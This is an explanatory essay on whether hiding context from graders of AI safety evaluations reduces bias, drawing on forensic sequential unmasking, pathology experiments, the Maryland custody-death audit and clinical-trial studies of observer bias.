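# Sequential unmasking in AI safety grading: does hiding context from graders reduce bias?

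## What is sequential unmasking, and how could it apply to grading AI outputs?

Sequential unmasking is a procedure from forensic science that controls when an examiner learns facts about a case. The examiner studies the evidence and writes down a conclusion before learning the facts that might bias it, such as whom the police suspect. A group of scientists and lawyers proposed it in 2008 for interpreting DNA. AI safety evaluation raises a similar concern, because the people who judge whether a model's output was safe may already know a good deal about the model.

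Suppose a user asks a model how to find the machines on an office network that still run an outdated file-sharing service. The model supplies a working scan command and adds that the user should have permission to run it. The command would be useful to both a network administrator and an intruder. Two graders receive this output and are told to mark it unsafe if it gives meaningful help to an attack. The organiser tells one of them that the model has an excellent safety record and tells the other nothing. The first marks the output safe and the second marks it unsafe. The remark about the safety record may have caused the difference, or the two graders may simply have disagreed. Under sequential unmasking, graders would learn about the safety record only after recording a verdict. The case for doing this depends on whether such remarks generally influence verdicts, and whether graders judge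 better when they learn them later.

### How a safety evaluation reaches a verdict

An evaluation starts with a set of prompts, each a question or a task. The model's response to a prompt is the output, which may be an answer, a whole conversation, or a record of the actions the model took. A human grader then compares the output with a standard and assigns a score or a verdict, such as safe or unsafe. The standard may be a rubric (written grading criteria), a reference answer (a correct or exemplary answer prepared beforehand), or both. A language model that does the grader's job is called an automated judge.

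Inspect, an evaluation framework published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses a simple version of this arrangement. An Inspect dataset is typically a table with a column of prompts, called inputs, and a column of targets, which are either literal answers or grading guidance. A scorer judges the output by comparing text, asking a model to grade it, or using a custom scheme. One tutorial example asks which attributes to set on cookies for strong security, and the target is "secure samesite and httponly". A correct answer could be worded in many ways, so UK AISI uses a model to grade it instead of matching text.

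The more judgement scoring requires, the more room there is for bias. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change measured safety, scored 80.7% of its observations by extracting a multiple-choice answer and matching it to a key. The researchers reasonably considered masking (withholding context from the grader) unnecessary for these, since expectations don't affect whether an answer matches a key. An automated judge scored the other 19.3%, after the researchers removed anything from the responses that might identify the model.

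### What contextual bias is

Context is everything a grader or examiner knows about a case besides the item being judged. Some context is task-relevant, meaning the judgement can't be made without it. For example, a grader must see the question to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Contextual bias is an unintended shift in judgement caused by context that should not affect it.

Contextual bias is a form of cognitive bias. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, describe cognitive bias as the influence of beliefs, expectations, motives or circumstances on how people collect, perceive or interpret information, so that two competent examiners can reach contradictory opinions about the same evidence. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, distinguishes this from intentional bias, as when an examiner deliberately leaves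 out a finding that would help the suspect. Examiners under contextual bias report honestly what they see, but their expectations have already affected what seemed worth noticing. Dror maintains that neither experience nor willpower protects against this, and that trying hard to suppress a bias can strengthen it. If Dror is right, telling graders to be fair will not help much, and the remedy has to be controlling what information they see and when they see it.

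Prejudice is different from this kind of bias because it is a standing attitude towards a group that a person carries from case to case. A remark about a safety record can sway a grader who has no feelings about the company that built the model. Sometimes both can affect the same case. After the Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. Mayfield's religion may have played a part, according to *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a short guide from CSAFE, a forensic research centre at Iowa State University. But Quigley-McBride and colleagues also describe influences that could have misled the examiners about anybody. A database search had offered Mayfield's print as a close match, the examiners studied it alongside the print from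 the scene without first evaluating each alone, and the colleagues who checked the identification knew the first examiner's conclusion.

Some disagreements come from noise rather than bias. In one experiment that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who saw the same prints on two occasions reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. That inconsistency would exist even if nobody knew anything about the suspect.

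### The 2008 procedure for DNA

When a crime-scene DNA sample is degraded, very small, or a mixture from several people, the analyst has to use judgment to decide what it contains. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* by Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues, pointed out that analysts commonly knew the suspect's profile while making that decision, and proposed changing the order of work.

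An example with invented figures shows why the order matters. A DNA profile records which variants, or alleles, a person carries at certain places on the genome, with at most two at each place. Suppose the sample from a sexual assault shows alleles 11, 14 and 17 at one place.

1. The analyst interprets the evidence sample alone. This means identifying the alleles, estimating how many people contributed (three alleles require at least two people), and judging how likely it is that the test missed an allele, which analysts call dropout.
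2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include a person as a possible contributor and which would exclude one.
3. The case file now yields the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be present. Here that is the victim, who carries 11 and 14, so the unknown contributor has to account for 17. If there are two contributors and nothing dropped out, that person carries 17 twice, or 17 together with 11 or 14. If an allele may have dropped out, the person carries 17 and possibly anything else. The analyst records the revised criteria.
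4. The laboratory computes how common such people are, still without any suspect's profile. With population frequencies of 0.1 for allele 11, 0.2 for allele 14 and 0.1 for allele 17, the strict reading gives 0.1² + 2(0.1 × 0.1) + 2(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.07, or 7% of people. The reading that allows for dropout gives 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%.
5. Only now does the laboratory compare the suspect.

If the suspect carries 17 and 19, the strict reading excludes this person and the dropout reading does not. An analyst who had seen the profile at the start might, in good faith, have found dropout plausible. If the suspect carries 14 and 17, both readings include this person, but the analyst might be tempted by the strict one because it makes the match look more telling, at 7% instead of 19%. Krane and colleagues feared both false inclusions and misleading statistics. Once the analyst has committed to a view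 on dropout and the laboratory has recorded the frequency, changing either to fit the suspect's profile would leave a record.

Someone still has to know the whole case, and Krane and colleagues gave that role to a case manager, who decides what to test and how, and who may supervise the work until a DNA profile exists. Analysts can still be given some context, such as the material a stain is on, which may call for a particular extraction method. But the analyst who interprets the results receives only what the interpretation requires. Because a case manager might reveal too much to the analyst, Krane and colleagues suggested an information firewall between the two roles as a longer-term safeguard. To show that laboratories could work this way, they pointed to cold hits, cases in which analysts interpret the evidence before anyone has a suspect to compare.

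### Confidence and second thoughts

The biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often such bias occurred, but the next version of the procedure dealt with a different weakness. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) interpret the 2008 rules as allowing examiners to revise their first analysis without limit after seeing the reference material, as long as they documented the changes. Documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

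Forbidding all changes would be too strict, since the reference sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight. The 2015 letter, which shares several signatories with the 2008 one, therefore proposed Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU). "Linear" means that examiners reason from the evidence to the suspect, never the reverse. LSU keeps the original order but restricts later changes, and the letter offers several ways to do this. For example, a laboratory could cap the number of changes at a proportion of the whole analysis, or let examiners add to their first analysis but delete nothing.

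In the design that the letter develops furthest, examiners state how confident they are in each judgement, using a number, a phrase or a colour code, before they see the reference material. If they called a judgement tentative at the time, revising it later is easy to justify. Changing a confident judgement requires more, perhaps a review by a second examiner who does not know the context, and a laboratory might prohibit such changes altogether. When an analysis contains many low-confidence judgements, expectation could easily decide the result, so Dror and colleagues suggest that several examiners analyse the evidence independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference sample.

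The letter reports no trial of these proposals. Its closest evidence is an FBI study of fingerprint work, in which one erroneous identification contained substantive revisions the examiner made after seeing the reference print. This is consistent with the concern about bias, but a single case cannot establish that the revisions caused the error.

### Extending the order to fields that need context

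LSU assumes that an examiner is comparing a trace with a reference sample. NIST's *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, an entry in a US glossary of forensic terms, still defines the procedure that way. But a pathologist classifying a death as natural, accident, suicide or homicide has no second sample to compare with the body, and needs some of the background to do the job properly. The same is true of an investigator at a crime scene.

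Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, in 2021 to cover such work, and hoped that it would reduce noise as well as bias. LSU-E treats every piece of information as something to place in a sequence. Quigley-McBride and colleagues define the three criteria that fix its place:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information might dispose the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
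- **Objectivity** is how little its meaning varies with the beliefs, feelings or knowledge of whoever reads it.
- **Relevance** is how essential it is to the analytic task.

The examiner begins with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forensic pathologist who examines the body and forms a view of it before reading the medical history.

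To make this usable, Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet on which the examiner names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and describes how to limit any harm it might do. In their sample ratings, higher numbers are worse. A suspect's confession scores 5 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, so a fingerprint examiner should not see it. A reference sample scores 4 for biasing power but only 1 for irrelevance. The examiner needs it despite the risk of bias, so hiding it would not work, but controlling when the examiner sees it might help. Ratings also change with the task. The type of crime, for example, is very relevant to a bloodstain analyst but hardly relevant to a fingerprint analyst.

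The criteria can conflict. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would review the file in a fictional child abuse case. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview first, then watch the recording, and leave the suspect's statement for last. Sixteen would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Otgaar and colleagues favoured the recording because it is more objective, but some respondents feared that the child's visible emotion would sway them. Both positions are defensible under LSU-E. Dror gives only a rough rule for such conflicts, which is to keep information that is very relevant and minimally biasing, and to think again when it is mildly relevant and extremely biasing. The 2026 review *Decision-making at the crime scene* found it still unclear how crime scene investigators could put the method into practice.

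### The counterparts in AI grading

Most of the forensic roles and steps have a recognisable partner in a safety evaluation.

| Forensic laboratory | AI safety grading |
|---|---|
| Evidence sample | The model's output, together with its prompt |
| Analyst | Grader, or automated judge |
| Case manager | Coordinator who holds the full file and decides what the grader sees, and when |
| Written criteria for including or excluding a person | Provisional verdict, with the rubric criteria and passages that support it |
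| Profile of an expected contributor, such as the victim | Facts that explain part of the output, such as the developer's instructions to the model |
| Population frequency, computed before the comparison | No exact partner; the nearest is a pass mark that the team sets in advance |
| Suspect's profile | Reference answer or expected verdict |
| Suspect's criminal record or confession; a colleague's conclusion | Model's name and safety record; an earlier grader's verdict |
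| Stated confidence and limits on changes (LSU) | Confidence beside the provisional verdict; a second grader reviews any reversal of a confident one |
| Rating each item to decide its place in the sequence (LSU-E) | The same rating for each fact about the model and its deployment |

For the scan command, the grader would read the user's question and the model's answer, enter "unsafe, fairly confident", and note that the command works as written. The coordinator might then disclose that the model was deployed as an assistant for a company's own network staff. If the grader then changes the verdict to "safe", the record shows both verdicts and the fact disclosed between them. Whether the grader should learn that fact at the first stage or the second depends on what a safety grader needs to know, and the forensic rules do not settle it.

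Some evaluation teams already hide some of this context from graders. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists scored 120 transcripts of psychiatric encounters involving AI systems. The researchers labelled the transcripts with random codes and withheld the study's hypothesis, the models' identities and any hint of which system they expected to do better. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of security tests on AI agents, two human reviewers classified 96 records without knowing the model, the type of attack or the labels assigned by earlier graders. The reviewers agreed on all 96, but the researchers had included only records they already considered interpretable, so the agreement is weak evidence of how masked reviewers would handle ambiguous ones.

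This kind of masking hides the equivalent of a suspect's name and record, but graders can often still see the reference answer, which is the equivalent of the suspect's profile. The psychiatrists, for example, graded every transcript against the scenario's answer key. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), human raters each scored 620 responses from a spreadsheet that hid which model wrote each response but showed the reference answer beside it. Under sequential unmasking, those raters would have entered a first score before seeing the reference answer.

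## Does hiding context change what experts decide?

Hiding context from graders is worth the effort only if the context would have changed their verdicts. Researchers have studied this question longest in human experts, mainly forensic examiners, pathologists and the doctors who assess patients in clinical trials. Like safety graders, these experts apply a standard to evidence that competent people can interpret differently, and they usually know things about the case that are not in the evidence.

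### The argument over acting before measuring

Jeffrey Wells objected to *Sequential Unmasking* on the grounds that nobody knew how often bias occurred in DNA laboratories. Without that knowledge, a laboratory that adopted the procedure would have no way to tell whether it had helped.

Krane and colleagues replied that DNA analysts were unlikely to be free of a tendency that psychologists had found in many other settings, and they cited studies of fingerprint, hair and psychological examinations. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, read those studies and was not persuaded. Several had tested students, including one in which neither the context nor the suspect's print changed how 48 forensic science students analysed a fingermark. Another had tested 180 mental health experts on insanity pleas and found no significant bias. Only two experiments, one with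 five qualified fingerprint experts and one with six, gave Ostrum some reason to think that context sways working professionals.

Krane and colleagues defended the older evidence with details that the original publications had left out. The twelve "college students" in a 1984 handwriting experiment had all completed training as document examiners, and four were qualified to testify in court. Six of the twelve received biasing information about a suspect and handwriting samples from that suspect alone. Four of these six wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed three forged cheques, one was undecided and one got it right. The other six received samples from three suspects and no biasing information, and all six correctly cleared everybody. That is a big difference for such a small study, but examiners who have three suspects to compare may be more careful whatever they know about them,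 so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the context.

The fingerprint evidence has a similar weakness. When the six experts re-examined prints they had judged before, they abandoned 5 of 24 earlier matches and 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. Those six changes are 12.5% of the 48 judgements, not far above the 10% that noise alone can produce in fingerprint work. Krane and colleagues, however, considered even one new false match in 48 judgements enough to justify a safeguard.

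The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Ostrum warned that a remedy adopted before anyone understood the problem might create worse problems. Krane and colleagues answered that sequential unmasking cost almost nothing, that some laboratories already used it, and that where a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, that burden should fall on people who deny that bias matters. Their argument is convincing for DNA, because an analyst loses little by seeing the suspect's profile later. It is less convincing where the examiner might need the hidden facts. It also doesn't answer Wells's point about results, since someone still has to check whether experts make different, and better, decisions when they learn the context later.

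### A child's death with two different backgrounds

The first experiment on pathologists came more than a decade later and concerned manner of death, the official classification of a death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) combined the experiment with an analysis of real death certificates.

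The certificates covered children under six who died in Nevada between 2009 and 2019. Officials classified almost the same share of Black and White children's deaths as accident or homicide, 23.5% and 23.3%. Within that group, however, they ruled homicide in 36% of the Black children's deaths and 24% of the White children's. The difference barely reached statistical significance (odds ratio 1.81, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.25). The stated sample of 1,024 fits these percentages only if it counts every death in the data, which would mean the comparison covers only about 240 accidents and homicides.

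Dror, Melinek and colleagues suspected that pathologists see more homicide rulings for Black children, come to expect them, and so make more of them. But they acknowledged that Black children in Nevada may really have died by homicide more often, and the death certificates contain nothing that would distinguish the two explanations.

For the experiment, the researchers emailed 713 people on the mailing list of the National Association of Medical Examiners (NAME), the main professional body for American forensic pathologists, and 133 took part. Each participant read about a three-and-a-half-year-old child who died shortly after reaching hospital. The caregiver reported finding the child unresponsive on the living-room floor. The examination found a skull fracture, bleeding around the brain, and bruises on the head, neck and limbs. The researchers deliberately chose a case that was not straightforward.

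All the pathologists received the same medical facts. Sixty-five were randomly assigned to read that the child was Black and the caregiver was the mother's boyfriend, while 68 read that the child was White and the caregiver was the grandmother.

| Ruling | Black child, mother's boyfriend (65) | White child, grandmother (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 23 (35%) | 9 (13%) |
| Accident | 4 (6%) | 19 (28%) |
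| Undetermined | 38 (58%) | 40 (59%) |

Among the 55 pathologists who chose homicide or accident, the odds of a homicide ruling were about twelve times higher in the boyfriend version (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 45.7). The interval is wide because it is based on so few people, but even its lower end is a large effect. Most pathologists in both groups declined to decide (last row of the table), and the context made no difference to how many did so, only to which ruling the others chose.

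### What the pathologists objected to

NAME and many of its members reacted angrily. According to Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out ‘Emotional’ Response to Controversial Study*, the paper drew nine commentaries, and with the replies the exchange reached 22 letters. In several of them, the writers demanded a retraction. The journal referred the complaints to its publisher's integrity group, the Committee on Publication Ethics and one author's university, and none found grounds to retract. In *Cognitive bias*, a presentation to a National Academies committee, Dror adds that the journal had another statistician check the analysis, and that the statistician found it correct. These reviews answer the accusations of misconduct, but several of the scientific objections deserve a separate answer.

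James Gill, then NAME's president, and others objected that the mailing list included pathologists without a forensic certificate. Dror, Melinek and colleagues replied that many kinds of official decide manner of death and that expertise doesn't protect anyone from bias. One of those who replied, writing in the magazine For the Defense, cited a 2017 survey in which 71% of forensic scientists saw bias as a problem for forensic science as a whole, 52% saw it as a problem in their own discipline, and 26% thought it could affect them personally. The survey shows why experts' confidence that they are immune to bias is poor evidence that they are. It doesn't show how certified forensic pathologists would have ruled on this case. Finding that out would require a larger sample with known credentials.

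Critics also complained about recruitment. *Authors' Response to Peterson et al* (2021), by Dror, Melinek and colleagues, quotes their point that NAME has a procedure for giving researchers its members' contact details, so that samples are complete and unbiased. The researchers had not used it. According to a commentary in New Thinking that is sympathetic to Dror, they explained that NAME had earlier refused to send its members a survey about cognitive bias. Gill also objected that participants weren't told the study was about bias, though telling them would have defeated the purpose. The response rate was 18.6%, so the people who answered may well differ from those who did not. This can't easily explain the gap between the two versions, because participants were randomly assigned, but it does make the size of the gap an unreliable guide to the whole profession.

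The most substantial objection was that the caregiver's identity is relevant. Peterson and colleagues, a group of more than 80 forensic pathologists, cited a study in which the odds ratio for abuse was 169.2 when the caregiver was a boyfriend and 0.34 when it was a grandmother, a 497-fold difference. On this view, the pathologists were right to rule differently in the two versions.

Dror, Melinek and colleagues called this the ecological fallacy, which means drawing a conclusion about an individual from a group average. The question was whether this particular boyfriend had killed this child. They added that the statistics may reflect suspicion, if investigators look harder at boyfriends and so find more abuse. The critics answered that every diagnosis applies general statistics to an individual patient, and that medicine would be impossible otherwise.

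The critics have the stronger case on that narrow point. If the injuries fit a fall and a beating equally well, they don't change the odds of homicide, and the caregiver's identity is legitimate evidence about what those odds were beforehand. The stronger argument on Dror's side is about how other people use the ruling. Courts and juries tend to take a pathologist's conclusion as a medical finding. Suppose a jury puts the odds of homicide at 4 to 1 because the caregiver was the boyfriend. It then hears that a pathologist ruled the death a homicide, and treats this as independent medical evidence that multiplies the odds by four again. The jury now puts the odds at 16 to 1 because it has counted the caregiver's identity twice. Dror, Melinek and colleagues worried that rulings could disguise non-medical evidence as medical findings in this way, and wanted reports to separate what the body shows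 from what the investigation suggests.

Finally, critics complained that the study changed the child's race and the caregiver together, so an effect of the caregiver alone could look like racial bias. The researchers had said in the original paper that they couldn't separate the two, and maintained that they were testing non-medical context in general. Ken Obenson, a pathologist who was mostly favourable to the study, suggested that varying race alone might have alerted participants to what was being tested. That seems unlikely, since each participant read only one version. Two more versions, one with a Black child and a grandmother and one with a White child and a boyfriend, would have let the researchers separate the effects of race and caregiver. However, spreading the 55 conclusive rulings over four versions would have left only about 14 in each.

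In the experiment, pathologists given identical medical facts ruled very differently when the background information changed. That was bias only if they should have ignored this information, and NAME's members and the researchers never agreed about that.

### Gunshot deaths, with the autopsy first or last

Everyone in the 2021 study received all the information at once, so it did not test sequential unmasking. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) varied the order of the information as well as its content. They sent 1,111 emails to members of the National Association of Medical Examiners (NAME), and 252 people responded, including medical examiners, forensic pathologists, coroners and death investigators.

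Each participant was to judge four real deaths, each from a single gunshot wound. The autopsy package for each case contained five to nine photographs of the wound and was the same for everybody. The context package contained a written history and photographs of the scene, and came in a suicide version and a homicide version. To make the versions convincing, the researchers altered some of the scene photographs, for example by removing a gun from under the body.

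In one case, a security guard shot a colleague at a warehouse, met police outside, and died of a wound to the back of the head. In the suicide version, she exchanged fire with the officers and hid behind a car, and the officers then heard a single shot. In the homicide version, she began to raise her gun and the officers opened fire.

Dror and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the two contexts, and to seeing it either before or after the autopsy photographs. Participants recorded a manner of death after the first package and could not change it. They then opened the second package and recorded another decision. The groups that saw the autopsy photographs first followed a simple form of sequential unmasking.

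The context largely determined what participants decided. Across the four cases, participants given the suicide context made 153 final decisions of suicide and 25 of homicide, while those given the homicide context made 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide. Otherwise, participants chose another category or gave no answer.

The rate at which decisions changed between the two stages was 16.3% when the context came first and 45.4% when it came second. These figures compare each group's totals at the two stages. In the warehouse case, for example, the group that saw the autopsy and then the suicide context went from 2 suicide rulings to 28 and from 22 homicide rulings to 3. Two people who changed their minds in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals, so the share of individuals who changed may have been higher.

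Dror and colleagues concluded that context outweighed the autopsy in either order. They did not report how often a group's decisions matched the context it had received, but this can be calculated from their table of decisions. The percentages below combine the four cases and leave out missing answers.

| Context | Order | First decisions matching the context | Final decisions matching the context |
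|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Autopsy, then context | 18 of 143 (13%) | 94 of 138 (68%) |
| Suicide | Context, then autopsy | 69 of 135 (51%) | 59 of 132 (45%) |
| Homicide | Autopsy, then context | 76 of 126 (60%) | 99 of 124 (80%) |
| Homicide | Context, then autopsy | 95 of 145 (66%) | 82 of 140 (59%) |

In both contexts, participants who saw the autopsy first ended up agreeing with the context more often than those who saw the autopsy last. If unmasking in stages is meant to make final decisions less dependent on context, it did the opposite here. This may be because people gave extra weight to whatever they had seen most recently. Groups that saw the autopsy last shifted slightly away from the context, while groups that saw the context last shifted strongly towards it.

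This comparison needs caution because participants left 474 of 1,008 final decisions blank. The share left blank was 54% in the group that saw the suicide context first and between 43% and 46% in the others. If people who stopped answering would have decided differently, the order effect could be smaller or larger than it looks. The groups also differed by chance. When two groups had seen only the same autopsy photographs, one ruled homicide 46% of the time and the other 60%. The order effects, at 23 and 21 percentage points, are larger than that 14-point gap, but not by a wide margin.

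The staged procedure recorded the influence of the context but did not prevent it. Participants who saw the autopsy and then the suicide context began with 66 homicide rulings and finished with 5. The first rulings show that many experts had thought the wounds pointed to homicide, and that the scene and the history changed their minds. Someone who read only the final rulings would think the experts had found the wounds typical of suicide.

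The experiment left out the forensic procedure's restrictions on revising a first judgement, which Linear Sequential Unmasking added in 2015. Participants could reverse themselves freely, without giving a reason or stating their confidence. A rule that sent every confident reversal to a second examiner might have produced fewer reversals, though the study doesn't show whether the remaining decisions would have been more accurate. A team that grades AI outputs in two stages will have two verdicts for each output, so it has to decide beforehand which to report and what to do when they differ.

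### When the context is the evidence

The gunshot study does not measure error, because the researchers wrote two contradictory histories for each death, which left no single correct answer to score decisions against. The final decisions that followed the context may have been good ones. A pathologist who learns that police officers shot the person should rule the death a homicide, whatever the wound looks like.

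Before either experiment, Andrew Baker, the chief medical examiner in Hennepin County, Minnesota, argued in *Forensic Pathology as a Forensic Science* (2016) that critics confuse bias with medical history, which no doctor can work without. He accepted that pathologists are as open to cognitive bias as anyone else. Manner of death in particular describes the circumstances in which someone died, and the body often doesn't reveal them.

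The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025), a report on deaths in custody, describes a case in which context affected an expert's decision. A 24-year-old man died after two and a half days in a tribal prison in Montana. Deland Weyrauch, a deputy medical examiner, began with police information and medical records, which mentioned a recent emergency room visit and a history of schizophrenia and methamphetamine use. The autopsy showed no obvious injury or disease, but microscopic examination of the kidneys showed that muscle tissue had been breaking down, which can stop the heart. Struggling against restraints can cause this breakdown, and so can some psychiatric drugs. Weyrauch obtained the prison's video, which showed the man sitting calmly in a restraint chair. The ambulance report then showed that the man had told the crew he had taken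 four bottles of medication, and that it was his first suicide attempt. Weyrauch certified the death as suicide, and told the committee that footage of a fight could have changed both the cause and the manner of death he certified.

Weyrauch did not follow sequential unmasking, having learned some of the man's history before the autopsy. But the decisive fact was a remark that no examination of the body could have uncovered. If a case manager had withheld it as potentially biasing, Weyrauch could not have reached the right answer.

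A subtler risk of hiding context is that an examiner who lacks a fact may not know what to examine, and some examinations are hard to repeat. The medical examiner in the George Floyd case deliberately did not watch the videos of the arrest before the autopsy, to avoid biasing it. The National Academies report cites Gill's observation that Floyd had no neck injury, and that the autopsy on its own could be explained by heart disease, drug intoxication or both. Dror considers the decision not to watch the videos first a misuse of LSU-E, under which an examiner should consider whether a video might guide an autopsy more than bias it, since it can show where on the body to look. AI graders face less of this risk because a transcript doesn't change, so they can reread it after learning something new.

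Dror agrees with Baker that pathologists need context, but they disagree about how freely pathologists may use it. Dror wants the profession to decide which kinds of information are legitimate, rank them, and report what each examiner knew. The National Academies committee took a position somewhere between theirs. It described sequential unmasking as a way to reach more independent conclusions, acknowledged that context sometimes improves conclusions, and left open who should decide what an examiner learns and when. It also said that bias is often easier to detect than to prevent, and that second reviews are especially good at detecting it.

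### Maryland's audit of deaths in custody

The largest recent second review of this kind took place in Maryland. More than 450 medical experts demanded a review of the state medical examiner's office after David Fowler, its former chief, testified in defence of Derek Chauvin, the police officer convicted of murdering Floyd. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Findings of Independent Audit of the Maryland Office* (2025) reports that a design team started with more than 1,300 deaths in custody between 2003 and 2019 and selected 87 in which someone had died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint. Jeff Kukucka, who developed LSU-E with Dror and co-wrote the 2021 study, managed the audit.

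The organisers removed extraneous or potentially biasing information from the files. Twelve outside forensic pathologists then reviewed the cases, initially without knowing the dead person's race or the office's original conclusion. Three of them, chosen at random, judged each case independently and discussed it only if they disagreed. The files still included information about the restraint, which the pathologists needed to judge the cases. They often complained that the files had too little detail about how long the restraint had lasted, and they wanted video.

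The reviewers disagreed with the original manner of death in 44 of the 87 cases. They judged 48 of the deaths to be homicides, while the office had found 12. In 36 cases, all three reviewers said homicide, while the office had ruled 29 of the deaths undetermined, 5 accidental and 2 natural. In another five cases, two of the three reviewers said homicide. The office had also been less likely to rule a death a homicide when the person was Black or when police had restrained the person.

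The audit can't show how much of this disagreement came from masking, because it had no comparison group of reviewers who knew the deceased's race and the original ruling. The reviewers also differed from the original examiners in other ways. They had no ties to the office and were working years later, after medical organisations had rejected "excited delirium", a diagnosis that appeared in 42 of the 87 cases. Some of the disagreement was about standards. Reviewers noted that the office had sometimes accepted that restraint contributed to a death but not ruled it a homicide, even though the rule is to do so whenever another person's actions contributed, regardless of intent.

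The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported that the audit was somewhat limited in its ability to prove bias in the original rulings but had found patterns consistent with it. At least part of such a pattern could have an innocent explanation, according to Dror's presentation, because deaths in custody receive more tests, and more tests can turn up more reasons for doubt. The National Academies committee considered the findings seriously worrying but warned against treating them as typical, because suspicion about one office had prompted the audit. In July 2026, the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families and Releasing* (2026) set out how the office would review 41 of the deaths individually to decide whether the evidence justifies reopening the cases.

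The audit is still a useful model of selective masking. Its organisers hid the earlier verdict and the characteristic most likely to prejudice a reviewer, disclosed the circumstances the question was about, and had three reviewers commit to a judgment before any discussion. To measure the effect of masking, they would have needed to give the same files, unmasked, to another set of reviewers.

### Two assessors for the same patient

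In some clinical trials, two people assess each patient's outcome, only one of whom knows which treatment the patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) pooled 21 such trials. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a patient's functioning had improved. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36%, measured by the odds ratio. In 2013, Hróbjartsson's group reported an exaggeration of 68% for subjective outcomes scored on a scale.

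An exaggeration of 36% can come from misjudging only a few patients. In an invented trial, 100 patients take a new drug and 100 take a placebo. The masked assessor finds that 50 patients in each group got worse, so the odds ratio is 1 and the drug has no effect. The unmasked assessor agrees about nearly everyone, but judges five borderline patients on the drug more leniently and five on the placebo more harshly. By this assessor's count, 45 patients got worse on the drug and 55 on the placebo. The odds ratio is now (45/55) ÷ (55/45), or 0.67, so a useless drug seems to cut the odds of getting worse by a third, even though the assessors disagreed about only 10 of 200 patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that the two kinds of assessor mostly agreed in the real trials too, and that a few patients produced the bias.

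*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), a much larger study from the MetaBLIND project, found no clear difference between masked and unmasked trials for outcomes that depended on an assessor's judgement. It covered 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials, and compared masked with unmasked trials within each meta-analysis. For the judgement-based outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and a lower number means that unmasked trials exaggerated the benefit.

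The two results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they come from different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgements of the same patient, so differences between patients or treatments could not explain a disagreement. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, and trials without masking may also differ from masked ones in their patients, doses or general quality. Those differences could hide a bias as easily as create one. Some assessors reported as masked may also have guessed the treatment, which would shrink the difference between masked and unmasked trials.

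An average across hundreds of trials can also hide errors in many of them, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Some assessors favour the new treatment, but others are sceptical of it, and in some of Hróbjartsson's trials the unmasked assessors were less generous than the masked ones. Selection may instead have exaggerated the bias in the 2012 review, since researchers are probably most inclined to pay for a second assessor when they already expect trouble.

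The two results are also statistically compatible. On MetaBLIND's scale, the 2012 estimate was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. A true average of 0.9, which would be a modest exaggeration, would fall within both that interval and MetaBLIND's.

The paired design gives better evidence than MetaBLIND that knowing the treatment can change a judgement. MetaBLIND is the better guide to how much masking would change the average published result, and suggests that the change may be very small. Safety evaluators can copy the paired design more easily than doctors can, since two graders can read the same output with only the context changed. Moustgaard and colleagues thought that masking might matter less than researchers commonly believe, or that their method might have missed its effect, and recommended keeping masking as a safeguard until others had repeated the study.

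## Which facts does a safety grader need, and which can be hidden?

Hiding a fact from a grader is harmless only when the grader doesn't need it. In the manner-of-death experiments, pathologists and researchers had never agreed on whether the caregiver's identity was needed to reach a judgment, so they disagreed about whether the results showed bias or good medicine. An evaluation team can avoid that argument by deciding, before grading starts, which facts a verdict may depend on.

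### A test for relevance

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, says in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that forensic examiners should rely only on task-relevant information. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, give a formal version of this rule based on the Commission's technical appendix. An examiner uses evidence E, such as a DNA sample, to evaluate a hypothesis H, such as "the suspect left this DNA". A further fact I is relevant if it changes how probable the evidence is when the hypothesis is true, or when it is false. In symbols, I is relevant if P(E | H and I) ≠ P(E | H) or P(E | not H and I) ≠ P(E | not H).

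If the laboratory accidentally got some of the suspect's DNA into the sample, that fact is relevant, because the sample would then match even if the suspect had left nothing at the scene. A confession is not relevant, because although it makes it more likely that the suspect left the DNA, it doesn't change what the sample should look like if the suspect did leave it.

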